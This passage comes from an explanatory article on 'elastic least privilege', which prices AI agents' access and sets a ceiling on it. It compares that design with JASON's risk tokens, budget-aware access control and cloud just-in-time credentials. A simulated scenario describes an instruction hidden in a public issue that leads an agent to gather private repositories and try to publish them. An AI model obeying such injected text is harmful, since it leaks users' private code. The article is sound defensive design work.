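- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

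The most serious injection attacks need all three properties. In Meta's example, a spam email instructs an assistant to forward its user's private messages to a stranger. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, denying it access to real data, or having a person check each draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. If a task requires all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

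An agent that follows the rule by never reading untrusted text can still delete the wrong records. Meta lists mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't cover, and describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

An agent can still repeat what it read in a file after its credential expires, because the text stays in its context. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, each property therefore stays on the session's record until the session ends and the system discards its context. Sub-agents inherit the record, and an agent can't clear it by starting a new session, because the issuer creates sessions only when an owner starts a task.

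Meta is more permissive and allows some configuration changes within a session. An agent could browse the web while it can communicate externally, then permanently lose that ability before it opens internal systems. The elastic design would deny this agent access to internal systems, because the session's record would still include the external channel. It would also stop an agent that had read public issues from moving private code to a public repository, even if the user asked it to. To allow this, the owner would have to approve an exception, or a trusted process would have to clean the code and pass it to a separate session.

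### What extra access costs

Each extra permission has a weight: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or who has access. A multiplier raises the price as the session approaches the ceiling:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − proximity to the ceiling)

Proximity is the share of the forbidden three-property combination that the session already has. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − proximity), which gives 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer refuses such a request before calculating a price.

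The coding assistant starts with a multiplier of 1.5 because it reads public issues, which are untrusted input. At minute 40, the user asks it to fix a failing build in the public repository. The model is shown two rates, 1.5 units a minute for reading the code and 12 for reading and writing. Writing to a public repository adds an external channel, which raises the multiplier to 3. The rate is then 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, where the 1 is for reading and the second 3 is for writing.

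| Minutes | Extra access | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–46 | Reading, to find the fault | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Reading and writing, to fix it | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The factor of 1.22 is a penalty for making a second request soon after the first. The agent publishes the fix at minute 52 and gives back both permissions, having used 93 units. Parkinson and colleagues compare this with an agent that requests both permissions at the start and holds them for 20 minutes, which uses 240 units. Most of the saving comes from giving access back promptly. If the second agent released both permissions after 12 minutes, it would use 144 units, so early release saves 96 units and delaying the request for write access saves another 51.

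The multiplier applies to all the extra access an agent holds, so requesting write access also doubles the charge for the read access it already has. An agent therefore can't avoid the multiplier by requesting a risky combination one piece at a time. The surcharge grows with each request, including refused ones, and fades over time, so an agent that keeps asking for access during an outage is charged more.

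In a second scenario, an instruction hidden in a public issue leads the agent to collect the user's private code. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and by the eighth its access uses 49.3 units of its budget a minute. The budget can't cover a ninth, so the issuer asks the owner to decide. The agent keeps asking, and the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories, which is plainly odd for an agent summarizing issues. About ten minutes after the ninth request, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws access to all eight. The ceiling blocks two attempts to publish the code, one of them after the agent has lost access to it.

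The budget didn't prevent the agent from accessing the private code. The agent had access to each of the eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes, and copying one can take seconds. Parkinson and colleagues credit the ceiling with stopping the leak and note that the budget limits exposure but not harm. They recommend that anything irreversible either fall under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

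These limits don't depend on the model's cooperation, but they rest on four assumptions. Every route by which the agent can act must pass through the issuer, the baseline must comply with the ceiling, the labels for the three properties must be correct, and the issuer must be able to revoke credentials quickly. The first is the hardest to satisfy, because a tool server that has kept an old token gives the agent access that the issuer can't count.

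### Risk budgets for people

The idea of charging for access comes from a 2004 report by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. The panel found that military staff were evading the rules on classified information because the rules were too rigid. The Washington Times (2004) quotes the panel's complaint that staff often gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings. JASON wanted to assess the risk of each transaction, since showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy.

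The JASON panel proposed tokens as a common measure of risk. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, quote its example, in which one token represents the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance on-screen access to one document for one day. They add that JASON offered no method for calculating a token's value.

JASON's aim was almost the opposite of least privilege. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the government to choose an acceptable level of risk and share information up to that level. Elastic least privilege also puts a price on risk, but uses it to encourage agents to hold less access.

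Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. Their system allows low-risk access and refuses high-risk access. For access in between, it can charge the risk to the person's line of credit. The researchers admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy already depends on guesses about the future.

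*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) adapted the idea for organisations that assign permissions by job. Everyone has a budget, every permission has a price, and permissions outside a person's role cost more. A nurse who needs to send patient records to a laboratory would pay less to send them encrypted. The budget also limits how many records a thief with the nurse's password could take.

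The case for flexible access rests partly on a study of eight Norwegian hospitals, where staff overrode a refusal in 17% of all record accesses. There were so many overrides that monitoring them for misuse was impractical. Approval prompts have a similar weakness, since a reviewer who sees too many requests can't examine each one properly.

Salim and colleagues raised several objections to their own scheme but didn't test it on people. Some of the objections are weaker for software.

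| Objection | With people | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Extra decisions | Staff have to weigh a price each time they need access | A model can compare prices without tiring, but may ignore them |
| Too little access | Staff may avoid access they need, to save their budget | A model may save budget and fail the task; the owner can approve a top-up |
| End-of-period spending | Staff may spend what is left before it expires | Continuous refilling removes the deadline |
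| Prices reveal secrets | A high price may attract curious staff to a celebrity's medical record | A high price may show a misled agent where the sensitive data is |
| Motive to save | Staff expect an audit if they run out | A model doesn't fear an audit, so the issuer has to enforce the budget |

Agents also create a new problem, because an injected instruction can make an agent waste its budget, which blocks legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues regard this as a loss of availability rather than a safety failure, and point out that an exhausted budget is a useful warning.

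### Just-in-time access in cloud guidance

Cloud providers already recommend just-in-time elevation, in which an agent receives extra permissions for a particular operation and loses them soon afterwards. AWS advises operators to give each task its own credentials, which expire after 15 to 60 minutes, and to handle elevated permissions through a workflow that grants and revokes them. On its AgentCore hosting service, an agent's main role covers everything it does, and the operator can't narrow that role for a single run. The agent can instead request temporary credentials with tighter limits.

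AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* adds controls outside the model. A policy checks every tool call and blocks anything it doesn't explicitly permit, a person must approve high-risk changes, and rate limits contain an agent that is stuck in a loop or following an injected instruction. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* tightens an agent's limits when it handles sensitive data or high-risk operations. A heuristic that widens access for complex tasks could loosen those limits when a task is both complex and dangerous.

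According to Parkinson and colleagues' comparison, just-in-time systems have upper limits and expiry times, but they grant access based on role or sensitivity and don't make further access harder to get as an agent accumulates it. The model also has no way to determine in advance which of two approaches would require less access.

An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is stricter. An agent whose task runs long may renew its token, but the renewal can never add permissions. Tokens can also outlast their tasks. In the article's example, 100 agents each run 1,000 two-minute tasks a day with 15-minute tokens, which leaves the tokens valid for a total of 21,666 hours a day after the work has finished. Even the shortest session that AWS recommends would leave that gap, so operators need a way to revoke access as soon as a task ends. The ban on adding permissions at renewal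 removes the danger of widening access during a task, but an agent that finds it needs to edit a file would have to get a new token some other way.

### What a complexity estimate could trigger

Elastic least privilege has no experimental results. Parkinson and colleagues generated their example with a short simulation, using settings they chose to make the design's behaviour visible. They don't know whether models would respond to prices or whether agents could finish ordinary work within a budget. They propose an experiment with four groups: one gets no help, one is told to prefer less privilege, one sees prices, and one sees prices and has an enforced budget. The earlier test of privilege labels suggests that models respond to such information, but the labels mostly changed the order in which models tried their tools.

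In this design, a complexity estimate could be used only to prompt a request for access. If the manager's request to compare four sales reports scores 7.3, the scaffold could ask for read access to those reports at the start, before the agent is refused. Whether to grant it would then depend on other evidence, such as the files the user named, the user's own permissions and the owner's limits. Progent similarly requires approval for any widening of access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential alone doesn't establish which actions someone has authorized.

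With that separation, a wrong score produces an unnecessary request if it is too high and delays a useful one if it is too low. The low score for "Delete the staging database" wouldn't matter, provided that deletion is outside the baseline and the agent has to ask for it whatever the score.

The separation works only if the issuer is stricter than the one in the published example. That issuer grants any request within the envelope that fits the budget, without checking whether the task requires it, so an agent summarizing public issues obtained access to eight private repositories. If a complexity score triggered requests under the same rules, an outsider who raised the score could gain temporary access to anything in the envelope. The issuer would also need evidence that the task requires the access, as Risk-Aware Causal Gating does.

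When a task looks complex, the agent could also present a plan for approval instead of a long series of permission prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the proposed code, so the difference doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous permission in a plan. But a plan that lists four reports to read and one overview to write is easier for a manager to check than the same permissions spread over dozens of prompts.
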